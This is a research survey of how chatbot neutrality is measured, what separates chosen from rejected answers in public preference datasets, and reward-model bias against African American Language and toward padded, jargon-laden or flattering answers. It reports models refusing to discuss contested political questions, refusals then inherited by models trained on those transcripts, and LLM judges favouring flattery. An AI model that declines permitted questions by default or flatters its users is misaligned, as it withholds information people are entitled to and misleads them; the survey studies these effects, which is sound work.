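By this measure, the balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. A default answer from Claude, Gemini or GPT was the most neutral on the other eight, so a default can be the best available choice.

The lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the defaults got higher approval from the conservative side. A developer therefore couldn't make these defaults neutral by shifting them all by the same amount in the same direction.

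### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for neutrality

AI companies also run tests, usually with an LLM judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. It combines them into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

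OpenAI measures slant here against its own written standard. It wrote reference answers to illustrate that standard and used them to check the judge. Even these answers, which were written to be objective, don't reach the ideal score of zero. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These figures would be easier to interpret if they were measured from the reference answers' scores instead of from zero.

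OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) measures a model's neutrality by how similarly it answers requests from opposing political sides. The model receives two requests on the same topic, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

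Not all of these were default answers. Anthropic ran the Claude models with the hidden instructions from its own chatbot, which call for balance on political questions. Grok and Llama also ran with their companies' instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the models' defaults.

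Anthropic has kept measuring even-handedness in newer models. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety report released with the model, gives bias results similar to those of earlier models.

A model can pass a symmetry test and still look slanted to readers. Grok did well on Anthropic's test, yet American raters had placed it furthest left a few months earlier. The versions may have differed, but the results are compatible even if they didn't. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, then recommend abolition when someone asks what the country should do. Anthropic includes some requests for the model's opinion in its test, but averages the results with those from many other tasks.

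Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, partly because LLM ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. When Anthropic checked its judge against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The models largely agree with each other, but they could both miss a slant that readers would notice.

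In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models were fairly neutral when answering but tended to take a side when judging two opposing answers, even though they could declare a tie. If a developer uses such a model to label preference pairs, the labels may favor one side although the model's own default answers look balanced.

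The neutral answers also depended on the instructions. In a pilot, GPT-4o often chose a side when Radharapu and colleagues didn't mention neutrality as an option. They then added that option in the main experiment, so that experiment's results overstate how neutral the models are by default.

### Refusing to choose

Some benchmarks treat a refusal as the neutral answer. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing model safety, uses 240 questions from TrustLLM, an earlier benchmark. One asks whether the model supports intervention to address wealth disparities or prefers to let the free market decide. Another asks whether it prefers music from its own cultural background or an eclectic mix. Some versions of the questions explicitly tell the model to pick one option. Its score is the percentage of questions on which it refuses to choose.

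OpenAI's judge would count an unjustified refusal to answer the wealth question as political bias, so the same reply could get full marks on one test of neutrality and lose marks on another.

Declining to choose is reasonable for the music question, since a chatbot has no cultural background. But on some questions a refusal implies an answer. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that each person must decide. This reply treats the comparison as a matter of opinion, a position almost nobody holds. Google quickly fixed the problem.

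Refusals can also favor the status quo. If a voter asks whether to abolish the death penalty and gets no arguments, the voter doesn't hear the case for change and the existing law stays in place. Hall told Harrison that even a neutral stance can have this effect, and that there is "no clean solution".

Evasive answers are harder to detect than open refusals. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second judge on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them didn't do what the user asked. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the answers that failed sounded helpful and neutral. A reader shown only one such answer might also see no slant in it.

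### Tests that prevent a balanced answer

Other tests make it hard for a model to be neutral. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

However, the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words and added other instructions, such as writing at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and found a similar result for GPT-5.5 under the newspaper's instructions. Removing the word limit cut the share of left-only answers to 62%, and removing all the added instructions cut it to 34%. Only the last figure describes default answers, about a third of which still gave only one side's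 arguments.

A model can also have a strong lean that its ordinary answers don't reveal. In an October 2026 study, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Most users also don't forbid hedging, so the study is weak evidence about default answers, but it shows that a balanced default wouldn't prove that the model has no lean.

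### Neutral to everyone, or neutral enough

Probably no answer can seem neutral to everyone. When GPT 5.4 gave both sides of the abortion question, approval among conservatives was 26% lower than for an answer that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute drops like this to people objecting to hearing the other side at all. One participant saw a balanced answer on school vouchers as slanted because it included a second side, and replied that "there are not two sides of this coin".

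The neutral point also depends on the country. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared about 148,000 texts by six models, covering 107 political issues, with the positions of Swedish parties. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) places every model except Grok around the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was the most consistently neutral, though Americans had rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted in 2025. The model versions and methods differ, but an answer near the middle in Sweden could easily seem left-leaning in the United States.

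An answer that both parties consider fair is a sensible baseline for comparing political answers in the United States, even if some voters reject it. In Hall's data, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. The balanced answers in the 2026 study lost less than 10% of approval on average compared with answers that took the participant's side, and 4% of their ratings were strongly negative, compared with 7% for defaults.

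Ratings can show whether readers see a particular default answer as neutral. Americans' average ratings showed a perceived slant in most of the defaults they rated, and a short instruction often produced an answer rated closer to neutral. Ratings can't establish whether an answer is accurate, because readers may see a true statement as slanted or a false one as fair. They also can't determine whose perceptions should set the neutral point.

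Political slant is also unusually easy for readers to notice, because parties give each side a name. Parties don't take positions on personal questions such as whether to lend money to a sister, so a default answer that leans towards personal boundaries could pass all of these political tests without readers noticing the slant.

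## Audits of widely used preference datasets: what separates chosen from rejected

The people who rated answers for political slant knew to look for it. Annotators who build preference datasets usually get a broader question, such as which answer is more helpful. The two answers they compare often come from the same model or from models with similar training, so both may lean the same way, as Llama's ordinary candidates often did in Meta's experiment. Several groups have therefore audited public datasets to measure the value gap, or how far the chosen and rejected answers differ in the values they express rather than in style or quality.

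### Counting the values in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. Each pair contains a conversation with an AI assistant and two versions of the assistant's last answer. Crowd workers picked the version that was more helpful or less harmful.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to catalog the values in HH-RLHF. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on "human value" and grouped the results into seven categories. To check their agreement, five researchers first labeled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then labeled 6,501 items from the dataset by hand.

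Information seeking was the largest category, with 36.96% of the items, followed by wisdom and knowledge, with 30.75%. Justice and human or animal rights was the smallest, with 3.12%, or 203 items.

Many of these labels describe the user's question more than the assistant's answer. A request from a user who needed a flu vaccination and wanted the nearest place to get one was labeled information seeking. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel was labeled wisdom and knowledge because the need was less urgent. An exchange in which a user asked how to buy a slave was labeled justice and rights, even though the assistant only asked whether the user was sure. Both answers in a pair reply to the same question, so labels like these can hardly distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. The low figure for justice may simply mean that few users raised the subject.

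Obi and colleagues then trained a small language model on the hand labels and used it to classify three whole datasets. For HH-RLHF, they reported results for the chosen and rejected texts separately, and the two sets were almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, information seeking 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice 1.76% of each.

This near-match is weak evidence that the answers express the same values. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or about a hundred words, and both texts in a pair open with the same conversation. In longer conversations, its input presumably excluded the final answers, which are the only part that differs. The totals can also match when the answers in each pair express different values. If one annotator picks a rights-based answer over a practical one and another does the reverse,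 the chosen and rejected columns have the same counts.

The audit allows no such comparison for the other two datasets. Obi and colleagues used only the first answer from each pair in OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4 has just one answer per instruction. Their audit is most useful as a description of what people talk about in these datasets. It also found some alarming "chosen" answers, including one that suggested changing the definition of "woman" when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women.

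### Measuring the gap within each pair

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compared the two answers in each pair directly. They adapted 550 questions from the PRISM dataset, covering 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and searched other datasets for similar conversations. GPT-4o then classified each conversation as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, with a probability for each option. A mildly favorable text might score 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose. The researchers checked 100 model answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

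They define the value gap as the distance between the two sets of scores:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \left(p_s^{\text{chosen}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\right)^2}$$

where $s$ runs over the three stances. Identical scores give a gap of 0, and the largest possible gap is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the chosen answer has the scores above and the rejected one scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is 0.14.

Bhatia and colleagues measured this gap in HH-RLHF and in UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs built from AI ratings of several models' answers. They plot the gaps without giving an average, and report that the gap was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed mainly in tone, wordiness and writing style. This is not surprising for UltraFeedback, because its ratings covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, none of which concerns which side an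 answer takes.

The measure does detect open disagreement. As a check, the researchers had another model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once for and once against a given value, and most of these pairs had a large gap. The measure is less likely to detect subtler differences. GPT-4o judged whole conversations, so the shared question may have pulled the two scores together. The topics are also broad. GPT-4o could judge that advice to set boundaries with a sister and advice to put family duty first both support "family and relationship values", which would make the gap close to zero.

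The formula also places full support, full opposition and full neutrality equally far apart, each 1.41 from the other two. A large gap can therefore mean either two opposing views or one view and a refusal to give any.

### How a refusal becomes a neutral default

Bhatia and colleagues also scored two SFT datasets, which have one answer per prompt. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, 72.3% of the relevant items were neutral. In Alpaca, whose instructions and answers come mostly from an older OpenAI model, 67% were supportive. Alpaca's figure may partly reflect its tasks, since almost any writer asked to list the benefits of solar power would produce a supportive text.

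"Neutral" here covers both balanced discussion and declining to take part. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral items from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. If that sample is typical, about 45% of WildChat's conversations on these topics are refusals and 27% are balanced. They attribute the high share of refusals to GPT-3.5, which generated the answers and often declined to discuss contested subjects.

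Later models can learn to decline to give opinions from GPT-3.5's recorded replies. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether their country should accept more immigrants, and GPT-3.5 replies that as an AI it has no opinion. WildChat stores the exchange. Another developer trains a model on WildChat to handle realistic requests, and that model learns to decline as well. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF barely changed that.

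If the second developer then samples two default answers from the new model to make a preference pair, both will probably be refusals. The annotator picks the more polite one, and the value gap is close to zero. That developer never decided that the model should avoid questions about immigration, but the model now avoids them by default.

### Separating what varies from what annotators prefer

Both of these audits started from a fixed list of values or topics. Movva and colleagues instead derived their list from the differences between answers. They applied their method to seven datasets, including Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset, after removing non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers.

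For each pair, an embedding model turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other, which largely removes what the answers have in common. The sparse autoencoder then summarizes the remaining differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model tests each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop those that fail. The descriptions that pass are the dataset's "measurable" preferences, found without looking at which answers won.

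Only then do the researchers bring in the annotators' choices, using

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z$ is how much more strongly answer $A$ shows the feature than answer $B$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $\beta$ captures how much annotators favor the feature once length is held equal.

A feature can vary often with little effect on which answer is chosen. In 12% of the pairs in Community Alignment, one answer gave a definite recommendation and the other said that it depends on the user. This difference changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 1 percentage point.

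The table shows some of the strongest preferences in each dataset. The numbers are changes in an answer's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Chosen more often | Chosen less often |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No actionable harmful advice (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer (−14) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Refusing a harmful request (+34) | Advice on getting away with wrongdoing (−30) |
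| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgment (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority (+17) | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
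| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Statements about being an AI (−20) |

The features found in HH-RLHF mostly concern harmful requests, clarifying questions and tone, and none describes a position on politics, religion or culture. This fits the small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found by a different method. But a list of 32 features will miss rare differences, so the dataset may still contain a few pairs in which the two responses take different positions on abortion.

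The HH-RLHF results are also the least complete. Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on their features with those of a reward model trained on the same choices. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF is still undescribed.

Values are much easier to find in the Community Alignment dataset, for which Meta asked for answers with diverse values. Annotators' preference for traditional, cautious choices differed by country, and their reactions to spiritual reflections and to sustainability differed with their political views.

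The 17-point advantage for traditional choices doesn't show that people prefer tradition to a model's default. The description combines tradition with caution, and Llama had written many of the competing answers to express some other value.

### When datasets reward opposite behavior

PRISM's participants were less likely to choose an answer that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic. They also marked down answers that asserted definite opinions, by 8 points, and favored a neutral discussion of religion by 9 points. Bhatia and colleagues' neutral category therefore combines refusals and neutral discussions, which PRISM's participants treated quite differently.

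Other preferences reverse from one dataset to the next. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favored refusing harmful requests, while refusing was the most unpopular feature on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the conflicting labels may partly cancel out.

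These reversals aren't simply differences in taste, because the prompts and candidate responses differ along with the people. The Reddit data compares comments by human users, using upvotes instead of an annotator's choice, so it includes no default model answer. On LMArena, visitors write their own prompts. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often complied. Visitors had overwhelmingly voted for the second model.

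Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on 1,000 of these pairs before training a reward model raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), with no measurable loss on other skills. The same swap moved 16 of 30 models in LMArena's rankings by at least 50 Elo points and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most people would probably support this correction, but the researchers had to decide for themselves that the voters were wrong, because the audit could only locate the disputed votes.

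### Who did the choosing

The people who label preference data are seldom representative of a chatbot's users. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's crowd workers were largely white, and about half of OpenAI's were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. Anthropic also chose applicants who wrote well, expecting them to judge answers better, while OpenAI chose applicants who often agreed with one another.

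Some projects select annotators who agree with the researchers. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a contractor tested about 200 candidates against the researchers' answer key and kept the 70 who matched it at least 90% of the time. This makes labels more consistent, which is useful when the question is whether an answer explains how to hide a crime. On a question about family duty, the same test would screen out people who disagree with the researchers, and the high agreement among the rest would be weak evidence of what the public thinks.

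Even selected annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. In about 39% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference. A dataset that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" loses this information, so anyone auditing its labels cannot tell a three-to-one vote from a unanimous one.

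### Does comparing answers change the verdict?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether rating each answer by itself leads to the same result as comparing two answers. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. In one task, the students rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked the better one or neither. The same students did both tasks at different times.

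To compare the results, the researchers turned the ratings into choices, counting the higher-rated answer as preferred and equal ratings as no preference. The two verdicts matched in 60% of cases. In 28% the student had a preference in one task but not the other, and in 12% the preferred answer changed.

Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with the format. No student did the same task twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind. Two students who compared the same pair agreed only 59% of the time, which means they disagreed about as often as one student's verdict changed between formats.

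Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks measure related but different things. They note that students disagreed most about mostly different pairs in each task, though with only two students per pair, chance could explain some of that mismatch too. The clearer finding is that agreement was about the same in both tasks. This is evidence against a common reason for using comparisons, which is that people agree more when they compare answers than when they rate them.

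Single ratings have an advantage when both answers share a fault. A student who finds both preachy can give each a 2. In a comparison, the same student can only pick the less preachy one or report no preference, and neither choice records the shared fault.

### Values that both answers share

The same limit applies to any audit that looks only at differences. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 pairs about lending money to relatives, and every answer recommends clear boundaries. A second dataset has 500 pairs in which both answers recommend boundaries and 500 in which both put family duty first. The value gap is zero in every pair in both datasets. The subtraction step used by Movva and colleagues would remove the advice from both datasets and leave only differences such as wording, even though all the answers in the first dataset take the same side of a question people disagree about.

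An auditor can tell these datasets apart only by scoring each answer separately and adding up the results, as Bhatia and colleagues did for WildChat and Alpaca. That would give 100% for boundaries in the first dataset and 50% in the second. The auditor would still need an outside comparison, such as a survey of what people would advise, to judge whether either figure is reasonable.

The small gaps in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback mean that annotators rarely had a chance to reject the values shared by the two answers they compared, not that these datasets are free of values.

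## Standard English and assistant style as the unmarked form

Chatbots reply in Standard English unless someone asks for something else, so annotators rarely compare answers in different dialects. Default answers also tend to share a style, with bulleted lists and a thorough, agreeable tone. Researchers test whether reward models favor these unmarked forms by changing only an answer's dialect or one feature of its style and measuring how the score changes.

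### Converting answers into African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. AAL has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, a speaker can leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers compared AAL with Standard English, which they call "White Mainstream English" because the term "Standard English" makes white Americans' usage seem neutral.

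The study started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. People picked some of the chosen answers, while others count as "chosen" only because a stronger model wrote them. Removing those with code left 1,843 examples. Two programs then rewrote the prompts and both answers in African American Language (AAL), one using ten grammar rules and the other using ten spelling rules that mimic pronunciation.

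AAL speakers had checked both programs in earlier studies. Three speakers found each grammar rule correct at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, that people wrote in AAL, each paired with a human-written Standard English version. These texts are more natural, but they have no prompts and don't resemble chatbot answers.

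### What the reward models preferred

All 17 reward models favored the chosen answer less often when RewardBench examples were converted to African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in the Standard English version but favored an answer that gave out the PIN in the AAL version.

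Both answers in this test were in AAL, so a general preference for Standard English can't explain the drop. The reward models were worse at telling good AAL answers from bad ones. Errors in the conversion may explain part of the drop, since Mire and colleagues assumed that the original labels still applied to the rewritten answers.

They then compared each answer with its translation. All 17 models scored the Standard English version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. (An effect size is the average difference divided by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) But on the human-written texts, six models scored Standard English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two had no clear preference.

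Mire and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to the missing prompts and the unusual type of text. The conversion could also contribute, since one rewritten answer has "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could easily treat as a typo. The texts that show a preference for Standard English most clearly are therefore also the least natural ones.

The user's dialect made little difference. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models still scored Standard English replies higher, with an average effect size of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in Standard English. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in Standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that all of them were already more likely to continue AAL text in Standard English than in AAL, with grammar as the strongest trigger.

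Annotators are very unlikely to have taught reward models this preference directly, because Mire and colleagues found very little African American Language in the public datasets used to train them. The models may have learned it from pretraining text, or they may have applied a general preference for fluent language to a dialect they had rarely seen.

### Comparing dialects side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that showing a model both dialects together can increase its bias against AAL. They asked three language models to rate the same 2,019 tweets, in AAL and in Standard English, for 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The AAL versions got worse ratings even when a model saw each tweet alone. The gap widened when the model saw both versions together, and widened further when the dialects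 were named. The effect of side-by-side comparison was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

An LLM judge might therefore treat an AAL answer more harshly when comparing it with a Standard English default than when scoring each answer separately. Kondapally and colleagues asked about traits of tweets, however, and the gap might be smaller if the judge were told to rate helpfulness. They also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, which reduced the average gap for tweets rated alone but not consistently for tweets shown side by side.

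### Is Standard English simply clearer?

A preference for Standard English may be reasonable. Schools teach it, and a chatbot that doesn't know a user's dialect has good reason to choose the form that most people can read easily. Speakers of African American Language (AAL) may also prefer that chatbots use it. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard English.

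This is a good argument for answering in Standard English, but it doesn't justify a reward model that is worse at detecting dangerous answers when the conversation is in AAL.

Reward models could also favor Standard English because it is more familiar to them, whether or not it is clearer. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured meaning and familiarity separately. An embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, gave AAL tweets and their Standard English versions a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. For rule-converted texts, the similarity was above 0.98. Yet in 93% of pairs, the AAL version was harder for language models to predict word by word. Yang also measured how training on each text would change a model's internal settings. The changes were less similar for an AAL text and its Standard English translation than for two unrelated Standard English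 texts.

The models in Yang's tests, including the recent GPT-5.5, also solved fewer reasoning problems when the problems were written in AAL. Splitting the text into single letters, to remove any disadvantage from how models normally divide up words, didn't consistently close the gap. Since the meaning was largely intact, the models' unfamiliarity with AAL is the more likely cause.

Yang's results for reward models are less consistent. The models scored isolated words found only in AAL higher than those found only in Standard English, but their penalties for AAL in full reasoning problems varied by task and model. This fits the mixed results on human-written texts better than it fits a uniform bias against AAL.

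None of these tests measured how easily people understand each version. To do that, researchers would have to give AAL speakers and other readers the same answers in both dialects, then test comprehension separately from preference.

### Adding one style feature at a time

Style is easier to study in this respect, because researchers have asked people and reward models to judge the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features common in chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one pair about exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version says "hemodynamic homeostasis".

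GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. They knew what they were testing, so the vagueness results are weaker evidence about ordinary readers.

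Four reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. This supports the view that a common assistant style can be popular because readers find it useful.

Length, however, divided the reward models from people. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people only 33.7%. The extra words were mostly padding, because the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Readers found the padded answers worse, so their preferences can't explain why a reward model scores those answers higher. The benchmark AlpacaEval now corrects for length. The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than the researchers did.

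The reward models chose the response with jargon 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of these pairs, while two judges choosing at random at the same rates would disagree on about 49%. The scores therefore did not help predict when people would accept jargon.

People chose flattering answers roughly half the time, and reward models chose them slightly less often. But three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose them about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge could make a chatbot more flattering than its users want.

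Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into stronger preferences. That is plausible for jargon, which people rejected once it was isolated, but less convincing for lists, since people also chose them much more often in the controlled pairs than in the training data.

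### Teaching reward models to prefer plain answers

To fix this, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding, vagueness or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and trained the reward model on the new pairs.

The table gives the changes after this training, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. "Disagreement" is how often the reward model's choice differed from most people's.

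| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

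The repair worked for vagueness and jargon, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The reward models also chose the padded version less often, but there is only weak evidence that they agreed with people more on length. The training may have overcorrected for lists and flattery, because the reward models hadn't favored either feature more than people did.

This risk arises because the feature appears only on the rejected side of the new pairs, so a reward model trained on them learns that the plain version is always better. A developer who applied the same method to lists would make paragraphs the new unmarked form, even though most people in this study preferred lists. It is safer to measure what people want before deciding which side to reject.

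### Did annotators cause the overuse of "delve"?

Chatbots also overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", and a popular explanation is that annotators rewarded them. Some writers have suggested that such words are common in the English of countries where AI companies hire annotators, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no support for this in a collection of texts from several varieties of English. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive, except that participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence.

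In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts written in 2020. One version had been trained only to predict text, while the other had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The second version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first. Of 32 words that earlier studies had called overused, 28 were more common in the second version's writing.

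They then had this version write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and picked 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one using many of these words and the other few. To approximate the workers AI companies often hire, they recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia. Nearly half failed attention or speed checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

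Juzek and Ward report this preference as statistically significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, which accounts for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. They report this result as significant too, because they compare the estimate with zero instead of with 50%.

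The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words, worried that participants would recognize them. In pairs where the abstract had "nuanced", participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, but it fits poorly with their explanation, because "nuanced" had shown the largest increase of any word.

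Even a true preference of 52.4% would be small, about 0.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Training could amplify it, since the same words would get a slightly higher score across many answers. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model to test this, and they acknowledge that sentence structure or other features could have affected people's choices. SFT may also have contributed to the difference between the two Llama versions. The experiment shows that annotators could have encouraged the overuse, but it is weak evidence that they caused it.

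*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists overused words in all 34 languages it covers, so the overuse isn't limited to English. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies a Mandarin construction that commercial chatbots use 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for human writers. Ten of the 12 open models tested used it fewer than 0.5 times, although most of them had been through SFT or DPO. Preference training may have caused the overuse in the commercial models, whose training is secret, but it doesn't always do so.

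### Do better benchmark scores mean less bias?

Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score wouldn't have helped much with dialect. The two most accurate models that Mire and colleagues tested scored 89% and 88% on the original RewardBench texts, then lost 4 and 5 points on the AAL versions.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 24 models with published RewardBench scores for social stereotypes. Each model scored two continuations of the same text, one that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Models with higher benchmark scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was negative (−0.37), but this could be due to chance.

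The positive correlations came mostly from differences between model families. Among models built on the same base, a higher benchmark score did not predict less racial or religious stereotyping. The base model was a better predictor, so improving a reward model's benchmark score might not reduce its bias at all.

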